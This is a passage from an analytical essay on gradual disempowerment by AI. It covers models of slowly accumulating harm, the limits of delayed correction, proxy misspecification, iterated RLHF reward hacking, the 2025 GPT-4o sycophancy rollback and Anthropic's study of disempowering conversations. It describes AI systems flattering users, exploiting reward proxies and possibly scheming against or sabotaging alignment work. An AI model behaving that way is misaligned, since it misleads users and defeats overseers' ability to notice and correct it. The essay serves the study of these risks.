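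David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gave a historical version of the argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that schooling and political rights made a country's people better soldiers and workers, so competition between countries favoured democracy. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud said. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, whose work they no longer need, but this is weak evidence against his argument about a whole population that nobody needed, because pensioners vote and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old.

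Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on a goal error, and it does not by itself show that developers would fail to correct one. It matters here because someone has to insist on a correction. The makers of the flattering assistant now have to worry about subscribers, journalists and voters. If most of their income came from automated companies, they could leave the flattery in place even after someone proved it harmful.

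Mowshowitz thinks the paper should have openly stated the assumption that people will let AI systems act without supervision, because anyone who insists on approving every decision will lose to competitors who don't. The economist Tyler Cowen had objected that humans were never in control, and that AI systems in rival countries are unlikely to collude against humans. Mowshowitz seems right to answer that the argument doesn't require collusion, because each company and government only has to do what is sensible for itself. Cowen's first point has more force. Undirected competition has often served people well, so pessimists have to explain why it would stop doing so, and the paper's explanation is that competition used to depend on people.

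One critic of Kulveit and colleagues argued that their scenario would be much less likely as long as three conditions held. AI systems would have to be aligned well enough that their makers could easily prevent blatant lying and tampering with measurements. No powerful society could give AI systems strong property rights before it was fairly confident of their goals. There also could not be an all-out global war. Under these conditions, owners could still redirect their AI systems, and politicians could replace any system with obviously bad results. The critic thought the conditions would probably hold, but saw perhaps a 20% chance that AI systems capable of replacing humans would scheme against them. The critic also conceded that any of the conditions would be hard to restore once lost.

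One of the paper's authors agreed with much of this but could still imagine serious disempowerment without any of the conditions fully failing. Businesses do a lot of harm without telling outright lies. An executive who finds the company doing harm to keep up with its rivals can close a department, but that will not stop the rivals. The author expected the limit on AI rights to fail first, in practice if not in law. The critic was unconvinced and asked for a concrete story in which every human loses power, including the shareholders who receive the profits.

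The critic has the stronger argument about where the process ends, but the three conditions offer little protection against a diffuse goal error. The flattering assistant meets all three, since it tells few outright lies, owns nothing and starts no wars. The critic also relies on people to act when the results become obviously bad, but a diffuse error may not produce obviously bad results until very late.

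*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) develops the objection about shareholders. If AI systems do all the work, their human owners get the income. That could concentrate power in very few hands, but it would not disempower everyone. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and these leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. As in premise 3, people would understand a gradual problem much better once it had begun, and they could also use powerful AI to respond.

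One of the paper's authors doubted that formal ownership would keep humans in control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends them. A reader objected that British kings did not lose their power seamlessly and subtly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown. If AI took over from human owners that way, people would certainly notice.

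The most important objection to the idea that slow, diffuse errors build up is that a mild goal error may not last. Gradual disempowerment is a distinct danger mainly when AI systems are persistently but only somewhat misaligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that by the time this danger arose, millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, far faster than humans can. If they were aligned enough to make progress, they would help build better-aligned successors, which would make more progress still. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment.

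This is probably the optimist's best argument about the long run, but it assumes that somebody can recognise progress. If AI researchers had learned to please the people who judged their work, they might produce convincing papers without reducing the flattery. The essay allows for this possibility. In its best version of the pessimistic scenario, companies sell subtly addictive AI systems that flatter their users, who gradually stop wanting AI that tells them the truth. They dismiss careful studies of the problem, partly because their AI systems remain reliable on questions whose answers are easy to check. The essay's guess is still that a world in which developers solved alignment and all humans lost power anyway is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

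In a comment on Mowshowitz's essay, one of the paper's authors wrote that the disagreement depends on whether giving everyone a perfectly loyal AI representative would make it easier or harder for people to solve problems that require them to act together. Cities in an arms race might send highly capable AI diplomats who negotiated a peace. Or the diplomats might invent new ways to commit themselves to threats, and the weaker cities might refuse any deal too complicated for them to trust. The author was not certain of the answer. History is little help, since better-educated countries have built elaborate international institutions and also fought two world wars.

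Whether people would correct an error they all knew about depends on the same question. If every company would prefer honest assistants but none can risk switching first, loyal representatives might arrange for all of them to switch at once.

### Small disruptions and a threshold

Harm can be dangerous without growing very large if it uses up a society's margin of safety. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual picture of a sudden AI takeover with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many less severe disruptions gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

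Suppose a country's banks can survive a year in which up to 3% of business loans fail, and in a normal year 2% do. Flattering AI assistants persuade enough people to borrow for weak plans that the figure rises to 2.5%, which the banks can absorb. Then a recession adds 0.8 percentage points. Without the flattery, the total would have been 2.8% and the banks would have survived. Instead it reaches 3.3%, the banks fail, and almost everyone blames the recession.

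The example counts against premise 3, since the gradual part of the harm gave no warning in proportion to the danger. It also shows why errors would be hard to attribute even after a disaster. But banks and their regulators know roughly where the threshold is from earlier crises, and banks can hold more capital to stay away from it.

Kasirzadeh gives three reasons why small disruptions could have large effects. Effects can be out of proportion to their causes, trouble in one part of a society can spread to others, and changes can feed back on each other. She imagines a 2035 in which convincing fakes have made people distrust the news, criminals have exploited insecure household devices, mass surveillance has discouraged dissent, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust makes it hard for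 governments to restore order, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

Most of the damage in this story comes from criminals and governments misusing AI, which requires no goal error. A diffuse goal error could still be one of the disruptions. For example, an assistant that confirmed whatever its users already believed would help destroy the trust a country needs in an emergency.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that crises can spread fast, but societies came through it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

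She also responds to the complaint that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. She considers the complexity an advantage because it gives a more realistic picture of how AI affects societies. That realism is valuable, but it does not answer the complaint. She leaves open how to find the critical thresholds and proposes computer simulations as the next step.

Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, draws heavily on the distinction between accumulative and sudden risk to argue that an existing model of how humanity might survive AI needs to allow for more ways an existential threat could arise. That is a reasonable demand. Kasirzadeh goes further and sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less likely than the sudden one. Without estimates of where the thresholds lie and how quickly societies recover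 between disruptions, there is little basis for ranking the two.

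## A worked model of accumulation, delay and repair

Optimists and pessimists agree that small harms can add up and that people repair some of them. Much of their disagreement is about how fast damage grows, how fast it heals, and how long a repair takes once somebody has noticed the harm. A small model can show which of these matters most. Its numbers are illustrative, so it can't predict when anything will happen.

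Let S be the damage that an error has done and that has not yet healed. It starts at zero and changes at the rate

S′ = a·e^(gt) − hS

where t is the time in years. The first term is new harm. At the start, the error does a units of harm a year, and this rises with the system's reach, meaning how many decisions it affects and how much depends on them. Reach grows at the rate g. The second term is healing, which removes a share h of the existing damage each year. Suppose that people notice the harm when S reaches 5, and that the damage locks in when S reaches 20. The time between these two points is the repair window, in which people have to trace the harm, decide to act, repair the system and spread the repair.

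In the flattering assistant example with a = 1, damage rises by one unit a year if the assistant's reach stays constant and none of the damage is repaired. People notice the damage in year 5 and it locks in at year 20. That leaves 15 years to correct it, which is enough time even for a slow regulator.

The outcome is better still if 10% of the damage heals each year. Damage then levels off at S = 10, where healing cancels the new harm. People notice after about seven years, and the damage never locks in even if they do nothing. Damage from an error half as harmful would never quite reach the level at which people notice it, but it would never lock in either.

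If the assistant's reach instead doubles every year and there is no healing, damage after t years is (a/g)(e^(gt) − 1), where g is about 0.69. People notice the harm after 2.2 years, 1.7 years before it locks in at 3.9. The 10% healing that prevented lock-in when reach was constant would now delay it by less than two months.

### Why a milder error barely helps

With constant reach and no healing, halving the initial harm doubles the repair window from 15 years to 30. If reach doubles every year, halving the initial harm delays lock-in by only about a year, because one more doubling of reach offsets the reduction. The table gives rounded results for progressively milder errors, without healing.

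| Initial harm per year (a) | People notice after | Damage locks in after | Repair window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.5 | 3.0 years | 4.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.1 | 5.2 years | 7.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.001 | 11.8 years | 13.8 years | 2.0 years |

Making the error a thousand times milder postpones lock-in by almost ten years. But nearly all of the extra time passes before anyone notices the problem, so nobody knows to use it.

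The reason is simple. The exact repair window is (1/g)·ln[(a + 20g)/(a + 5g)]. As a gets smaller, this approaches (1/g)·ln(20/5), and a drops out. By the time people notice a very mild error, its damage is doubling about as fast as the system's reach. Going from 5 to 20 takes two doublings, so people have two years. In general, under steady exponential growth,

repair window → doubling time × log2(lock-in level ÷ noticing level).

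The window can never be longer than this limit, even with healing at a constant rate, because damage that starts from zero always grows, in percentage terms, at least as fast as reach.

Premise 3 of the optimist's argument was that slow harm leaves time to act. In this model, the time people have depends on how fast the system is spreading and how early they notice the harm, and hardly at all on how mild the error was at first. Noticing the harm at half the level adds only one doubling time. To get a ten-year window while reach doubles every year, people would have to notice a mild error when its damage was about a thousandth of the lock-in level. If reach doubled only every five years, they could get the same window without better detection.

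### What would widen the window

The result depends above all on exponential growth continuing until lock-in. Suppose instead that the assistant's reach grows tenfold and then stops, while 10% of the damage heals each year. An error with an initial harm of 1 would end up doing 10 units of harm a year, and total damage would rise toward 100, far past the lock-in level. With an initial harm of 0.1, total damage would level off at 10 and never reach lock-in. So an error's mildness matters a great deal if growth stops early enough. The number of users has an obvious limit, but reach also grows when the same people hand over more important decisions, and it's harder to say where that would end.

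Better AI could also speed up healing. If healing grew at the same rate as reach, the equation would become S′ = e^(gt)(a − hS). This is the constant-reach equation with everything happening faster, so damage would again level off at 10. If healing doubled every two years while reach doubled every year, damage would eventually double every two years, and the window for a mild error would approach four years. If healing grew faster than reach, damage would eventually shrink.

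*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of a race between capability and oversight. When oversight gets a fixed share of effort, the long-run outcome depends on the growth exponents, and the size of the share affects it only if the exponents are exactly balanced. The share could still matter a lot in the shorter term. A developer who promises a larger safety team would therefore want to know whether the team's work speeds up as the models improve.

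Growth could also be faster than exponential, which would shorten the window. Li and colleagues study a feedback law in which AI speeds up AI research. With their illustrative values, each doubling of software quality takes about 24% less time than the one before. An error's reach might not grow in the same way, since people may adopt new systems more slowly than developers improve them.

Finally, the lock-in level might rise. Hanson argued that losses to imperfect agents grow roughly in proportion to the value the agents produce, and that a richer society can bear larger losses. If the lock-in level grew in step with reach, the assistant's damage would never exceed about 7% of that level, even with no healing. Pessimists therefore need to identify damage that wealth does not make easier to bear. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) suggests one example, the loss of human skills. In its model,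 dependence on AI becomes irreversible once AI passes a critical level of capability, and a society that then lost its AI could not recover the skills through policy alone. A small improvement in AI could cross this threshold without much warning. The loss of skills doesn't require a goal error, though a flattering assistant that weakened its users' judgement could contribute to it.

### Corrections that arrive late

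In the model so far, a repair comes either in time or too late. Developers usually make many small adjustments instead, and adjustments based on old information can make an error worse even when its reach is constant.

Let x be how much more the assistant flatters people than its makers intended, so that a negative x means it is too harsh. The makers adjust it in proportion to the error in their data, but the data are τ years old:

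x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ)

Here k is the strength of the correction. Suppose k is 1, the data are two years old, and the assistant has long been one unit too flattering when the makers start to correct it. After a year the excess flattery is gone, but their data still show it for two more years, so they keep making the assistant less flattering. By year 3 it is 1.5 units too harsh. They reverse course, again too late, and shortly before year 7 it is 2.1 units too flattering, more than twice the original error.

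The appendix to *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) sets out the standard way to find when such swings die away. Try a solution of the form e^(λt). The equation then requires λ = −k·e^(−λτ). The swings shrink if the real part of λ is negative and grow if it is positive, so at the boundary λ is purely imaginary and can be written ib. Separating the real and imaginary parts gives cos(bτ) = 0 and b = k·sin(bτ). The first boundary is where bτ = π/2 and b = k. The error therefore settles only if

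kτ < π/2, or about 1.57.

In the example, kτ was 2. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes the behaviour on either side of the boundary. If kτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), a constant initial error shrinks smoothly to zero. Between 0.37 and 1.57, the correction overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last. Above 1.57, the swings grow.

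A developer with old data can compensate by correcting gently. If the data are two years old, any k below about 0.79 will eventually work, and one below about 0.18 will also avoid overshooting. It also helps if some data arrive sooner than others. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that a loop with a mixture of delays is stable whenever a loop with a single delay of the same average length would be.

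But gentle correction is not enough if the error also grows by itself. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, analyse a case equivalent to

x′(t) = ρ·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

where ρ is the error's own growth rate. The correction has to be strong enough to outpace the growth but weak enough not to overshoot. Once the delay reaches 1/ρ, no value of k does both. For an error that would otherwise double every year, that limit is about 1.4 years, so developers with two-year-old data could not settle it by any correction of this kind.

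Kunisch and Rodrigues overcome the delay by acting on a forecast of where the system will be when the correction takes effect. Engineers can do this when they have a good model of the system. The assistant's makers would need to know how flattery changes as the product and its users change, which would be hard when they have only just discovered the flattery.

### A proxy that leaves something out

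The accumulation model assumes that an error keeps doing harm as a system's reach grows. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains how training on an incomplete proxy could have that effect. In the paper's model, a human cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The human gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the features, and the robot keeps changing the world to maximize the proxy.

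One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers revenue and quality but leaves out diversity, which is costly to measure, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

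Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total value of 16, and none of them can fall below zero. As the robot moves resources evenly towards revenue and quality, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four amounts are 5. At this point the designers have no reason to complain. But the proxy can still go up, so the robot continues until revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14, less than at the start.

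The robot ends up there because it could still raise the proxy by shifting anything left in diversity or well-being to revenue or quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every omitted feature ends at its minimum.

That may be tolerable if the minimum is not too bad, but their main theorem concerns cases where it is very bad. If at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, the loss has no limit, in the sense that optimising the proxy will eventually push total value below any given level, however low.

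The theorem requires the set of possible states at or above any given level of value to be closed and bounded. Roughly, states far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Sufficiently strong diminishing returns can ensure this, because each extra unit of revenue then adds less value or uses more resources than the one before. The theorem fails if the features are perfect substitutes. If people valued revenue and well-being equally in any quantity, and the robot could always exchange one unit for the other, it could reduce well-being forever without making anyone worse off.

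Diminishing returns are realistic for most things people care about. The requirement that an omitted feature can fall far enough is more doubtful for the flattering assistant, because a user's judgement can get only so bad and people might stop following the advice. The theorem also does not establish when the loss will come, only that it will if the robot keeps optimising for long enough. In practice, developers often stop training early or penalise a system for moving too far from its starting point.

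*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows why those limits matter. It studies fixed objectives that judge an AI system only by outcomes, and proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. But it also proves that, with a suitable objective and the right limit on capability, the system can do better than one that knows nothing about its environment or its designers' wishes.

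A small mistake in the proxy is not automatically safe either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any amount of misspecification, however small, a catastrophic proxy exists. The proof uses a rather contrived proxy that differs from human values only in a tiny region around the worst possible outcome. The researchers expect most natural proxies that meet a strict standard of accuracy to be well aligned, so their theorem is weak evidence about the proxies developers would use.

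### Updating the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a result that supports iterative correction. In their model, the human inspects the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Without further assumptions, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from omitted features only what it can use to raise the proxy.

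At each inspection, the human can then set the proxy to the features where a little more resource would do the most good. Small transfers to those features increase the total value. In the content example, a little more resource at first does seven times as much good in revenue and quality as in diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is a good one. When all four amounts reach 5, a little more resource would do equal good in each, and the human should stop the robot.

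This rule guarantees improvement as long as the robot cannot move too far between inspections. The limit is on its speed multiplied by the time between inspections, so if the robot gets twice as fast, the human may have to inspect the world twice as often. If the robot's speed doubled every year, annual inspections would have to become roughly weekly within six years.

Experiments with language models partly support this optimism. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, put a small model through four rounds of approval training. In each round they collected new comparisons of its latest answers and retrained the proxy reward model. A much larger reward model stood in for human raters. The gap between the proxy and this stand-in narrowed from round to round, but most of the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some exploitation of the proxy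 remained after four. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable method. Models that continued from a badly over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better proxy.

Updating can also entrench an error. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which a model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Developers then retrain the reward model on those answers, which can reinforce the mistake. In small simulations, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. The paper proposes a correction that accounts for how the model's current answers will affect the future reward model. On a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, a version that consulted the simulated human preferences directly when choosing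 between answers beat standard training in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. A version without that direct access won only 55%.

A successful repair may also stop working with longer training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that repaired proxies produced near-optimal behaviour in new systems for three simulated tasks: traffic control, blood glucose management and pandemic response. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when the researchers trained the new system for much longer than they had during the repair. A developer who fixes the flattery in one version of the assistant might have to check for it again after training the next version for longer.

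The favourable results all depend on somebody having good information about what people want. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human sees every feature of the world accurately at each inspection, including those the proxy omits. Wolf and colleagues' simulated rater cannot misjudge an answer, because its preferences define what counts as a good one. The flattering assistant's makers, by contrast, rely on user ratings. If they updated the proxy from those ratings every week, they would meet any requirement for frequent updates and still leave the flattery in place.

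## Can slow, diffuse errors be noticed and traced?

Premise 2 of the optimist's argument was that losses that add up to a large total will show in aggregate figures. Whether they do depends partly on sample size, because the smaller an effect is, the more people a researcher has to observe to distinguish it from chance.

Suppose a researcher gives the flattering assistant to one randomly chosen group and an honest assistant to another, and later compares the groups on something like income or a test of judgement. Let d be the true difference between the two averages in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people vary. One standard deviation on an IQ test is 15 points, so a d of 0.1 would be 1.5 points. With n people in each group, chance makes the measured difference vary with a standard deviation of √(2/n). Researchers usually accept a difference as real if it is more than 1.96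 times that size, which would happen by chance only 5% of the time. For a study to have an 80% probability of reaching that mark, the true difference has to be about 2.80 times that size. Setting d = 2.80·√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,570 people per group, a shift of 0.01 takes 157,000, and a shift of 0.001 takes 15.7 million.

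The largest developers have enough users to detect even the smallest of these effects. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so two groups of 15.7 million would be about 4% of them. In the earlier example, flattery raised the failure rate of new businesses from 20% to 20.2%. Detecting that difference (d = 0.005) would take about 630,000 new businesses per group. In a country where a million businesses open each year, filling both groups would take every business opened over 15 months.

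Academic researchers are much less able to detect small effects. A trial with 500 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more, so finding no harm would not rule out a shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

### What large numbers do not fix

A bigger study reduces random error but not bias. People who ask an AI system about their business plans probably differ from people who ask an accountant. Suppose that difference shifts the measured outcome by 0.01 standard deviations, while the true effect of flattery is 0.001. A comparison of users with non-users would then show an effect that is roughly ten times too large or in the wrong direction, and with 15.7 million people in each group, the result would be highly statistically significant. Developers can avoid this bias by randomly assigning people to versions, as they already do when they test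 an update on some of their users.

Random assignment works only if the comparison group doesn't get the flattery elsewhere. If rival products give that group half as much flattery as the other group gets, the difference between the groups is halved, and the study needs four times as many people. If they give it nine tenths as much, the study needs a hundred times as many. For an effect of 0.001, that is 1.57 billion people per group, which no developer has. The comparison is therefore easiest early in adoption, when the harm has had the least time to appear.

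The follow-up also has to last as long as the harm takes to appear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so a ten-year trial would mostly measure products that are no longer sold. It could show that assistants of this kind weaken people's judgement, which would be worth knowing, but a developer could hardly learn from it which design choice to reverse.

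Choosing what to measure is harder still. A developer who doesn't know what harm to expect could test a hundred outcomes, but would get about five false alarms by chance. The simplest remedy is to demand stronger evidence for each outcome, which takes only about 2.4 times as many people. But the search also requires records of all those outcomes, which the assistant's makers lack and users have good reasons not to provide.

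Averages also hide harm that falls on a few people. Suppose the assistant lowers the judgement of one user in a hundred by 0.1 standard deviations and has no effect on the rest. The average falls by only 0.001 standard deviations, so a study of all users needs 15.7 million people per group. A researcher who knew beforehand which users were susceptible would need only 1,570 of them per group. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) recommends examining how effects differ between people, but warns that badly designed searches for harmed subgroups produce unreliable findings. A researcher who compares enough subgroups is likely to find one that appears harmed by chance.

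### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI encountered a crude version of the problem when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had not intended any of this, so it was a goal error.

The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

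OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic version of the model. Standard tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who compared it with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

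A larger comparison would only have made OpenAI more confident. The company said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, and it finished about 24 hours later, five days after the release began.

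Optimists can fairly point out that OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, without waiting for a court or a regulator. The known release date also made the harm easy to trace to the update. OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release. This may matter more than the quick fix, since it gives the company a way to catch milder flattery next time.

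But the routine measurements had been misleading, and the error came to light because it was so strong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. People could post such answers for others to see, whereas a thumbs-up records only that somebody was pleased. If the flattery had been a tenth as strong, the testers might not have sensed a problem, and people would have had fewer outrageous answers to post.

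Because the change was sudden, people could also compare the new version with a noticeably different one. If the same flattery had arrived in twenty small steps over two years, each version would have seemed normal beside the one before. OpenAI could also return to an earlier version, which it described as more balanced, without knowing how much flattery remained in it. It did not withdraw GPT-4o itself until much later.

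Even here, OpenAI could only partly explain the error, although it had full records of the training and the error had appeared overnight. It traced the harm to the update in days, but had more trouble tracing it to a particular design choice, and wrote only that each of the changes "may have played a part".

### Reading a million conversations

Developers can also look for problems in people's conversations with their models. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, of the AI company Anthropic, did this with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment. They used Anthropic's Claude models to analyse 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week of December 2025.

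The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI system. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases a day.

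The risk was highest in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of use. When users' beliefs were at risk, it was usually because Claude agreed too readily with what they already thought, and seldom because it made things up.

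These figures are reassuring about extreme cases, but less so about the flattering assistant. Sharma and colleagues' scale rates confirming a delusion as severe, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and mere sycophancy or letting a small error pass as mild. Most of the flattering assistant's answers would fall below the levels on which the study concentrates. The automatic ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell a delusion from an ordinary chat, but it may not be enough to tell a faultless answer from a mildly flattering one, because those differ by only one level.

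Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of all conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. In another 0.018%, users had done things that did not reflect their own values, such as sending messages Claude had written, and later regretted them. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who come to regret advice don't always return to say so.

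User ratings would not have revealed most of this, because they mainly help detect harms that users recognise. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, even where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, often because they had already noticed and regretted it.

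Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model would penalise disempowering answers. They used 360 invented prompts designed to elicit such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers choose between them. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. That result is better than raw user ratings would suggest, but the usual training signal still offered little protection on these prompts.

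In the rated sample, the share of interactions with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It stayed below 10%. The share rose partly because people talked to Claude more about personal matters, but it also rose within those subjects.

Sharma and colleagues could not establish what caused the rise. Its timing roughly matched the release of two new Claude models, but it was spread over several months, so the releases alone cannot explain it. Users may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles. Or the models may have got better at ordinary tasks, so that fewer people submitted ratings to complain about basic failures. Troubling conversations would then make up a larger share of the rated ones, and part of the rise would come from this change in which conversations were rated.

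This is some of the best evidence on attribution, and it favours the pessimist. People who had access to a developer's own data and knew the date of every release found a worrying trend, but could not tell whether the product, its users or the sample had changed. Anthropic could have answered much of the question by keeping a random group of users on the older models for a few months. This would have been feasible, though awkward while the company was trying to sell the new models.

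The study gives the optimist more support on noticing errors. AI readers went through 1.5 million conversations, which no group of human readers could have done, and much of what they found would never have led to a complaint. The researchers also published their prompts so that other developers could run the same analysis. Premise 5, that better AI makes faults easier to find, looks right for faults that show within a single conversation.

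### When every answer passes

Some faults may not show within a single conversation. Li, Jiang and Liu imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each time, the assistant acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. But over many sessions it learns which explanations the person accepts, and other explanations become harder to consider. Sharma and colleagues could not have detected this, because they examined each conversation separately to protect privacy.

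Li, Jiang and Liu give three reasons why harms that accumulate are hard to see. First, there may be no event to attract attention. Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and show it to others, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves nothing as clear to inspect. Second, cause and effect are hard to separate. If a user becomes more isolated, the assistant may have contributed, or the user may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Third, the harm is hard to measure. A developer needs only a scoring rule to test an answer, but to test for a change in a person they have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and reasonable people will choose differently.

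Li, Jiang and Liu argue largely by analogy with social media, where Narayanan and Kapoor concede that correction has gone badly. The analogy suggests what to look for, but it can't show that assistants do similar damage, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it does. They note studies in which people who used AI companions over a week felt momentarily less lonely. They are right that difficulty in detecting a harm is no evidence that the harm is absent, but pessimists sometimes write as though the difficulty were evidence that the harm is present, which it isn't either.

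### What gets into the records

Public records of AI failures have a similar gap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which AI systems caused or contributed to harm. They compared 1,901 of these with the reports that US-listed companies must file for investors. The reports must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so the comparison shows which kinds of harm the companies acknowledge.

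Of the 1,901 incidents, 796 were system failures, such as errors and security breaches. Only 169, or about 9%, were what the researchers call social system harms, which damage democratic processes, the distribution of power or the information people rely on. These categories don't quite match the distinction between sharp and diffuse errors. A disinformation campaign, for example, usually involves people misusing a system that has no goal error.

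The 9% also depends as much on how the databases are compiled as on what happens in the world. They rely on media coverage, and each entry is something that somebody recognised as a harmful event or episode. If the flattering assistant caused 2,000 extra business failures a year, the databases would probably contain no entry for it. The small number of recorded social harms is therefore weak evidence that such harms are rare.

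The gap was wider in the companies' own filings. For 165 of the 169 social system harms, the company did not mention that type of risk in its filings either before or after the incident. The same was true of only a third of system failures. The share without a mention fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26 for system failures, but for social system harms it fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since then.

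Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the first type of risk in its filings but not the second.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies report a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A person who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, but harm to the public at large rarely gives any individual a claim. They cannot confirm this explanation because they observed what companies reported but not what the incidents cost. Their comparison also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most widely used chatbots.

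Lawsuits over chatbots fit the explanation, since they began with identifiable victims, including teenagers whose families blamed a chatbot for their deaths. Such cases can also expose a milder form of the same fault, because a court can make a company hand over its internal records. But a company can respond by protecting only the users in obvious danger, so its assistant may direct anyone in a crisis to a helpline and still flatter everyone else about their business plans.

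Better records might help more. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. This supports the optimist's faith in statistics, provided someone is required to collect them. But unlike a mine recording injuries, an AI company would first have to decide what counts as worse judgement in a user.

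### Distinct events can be missed too

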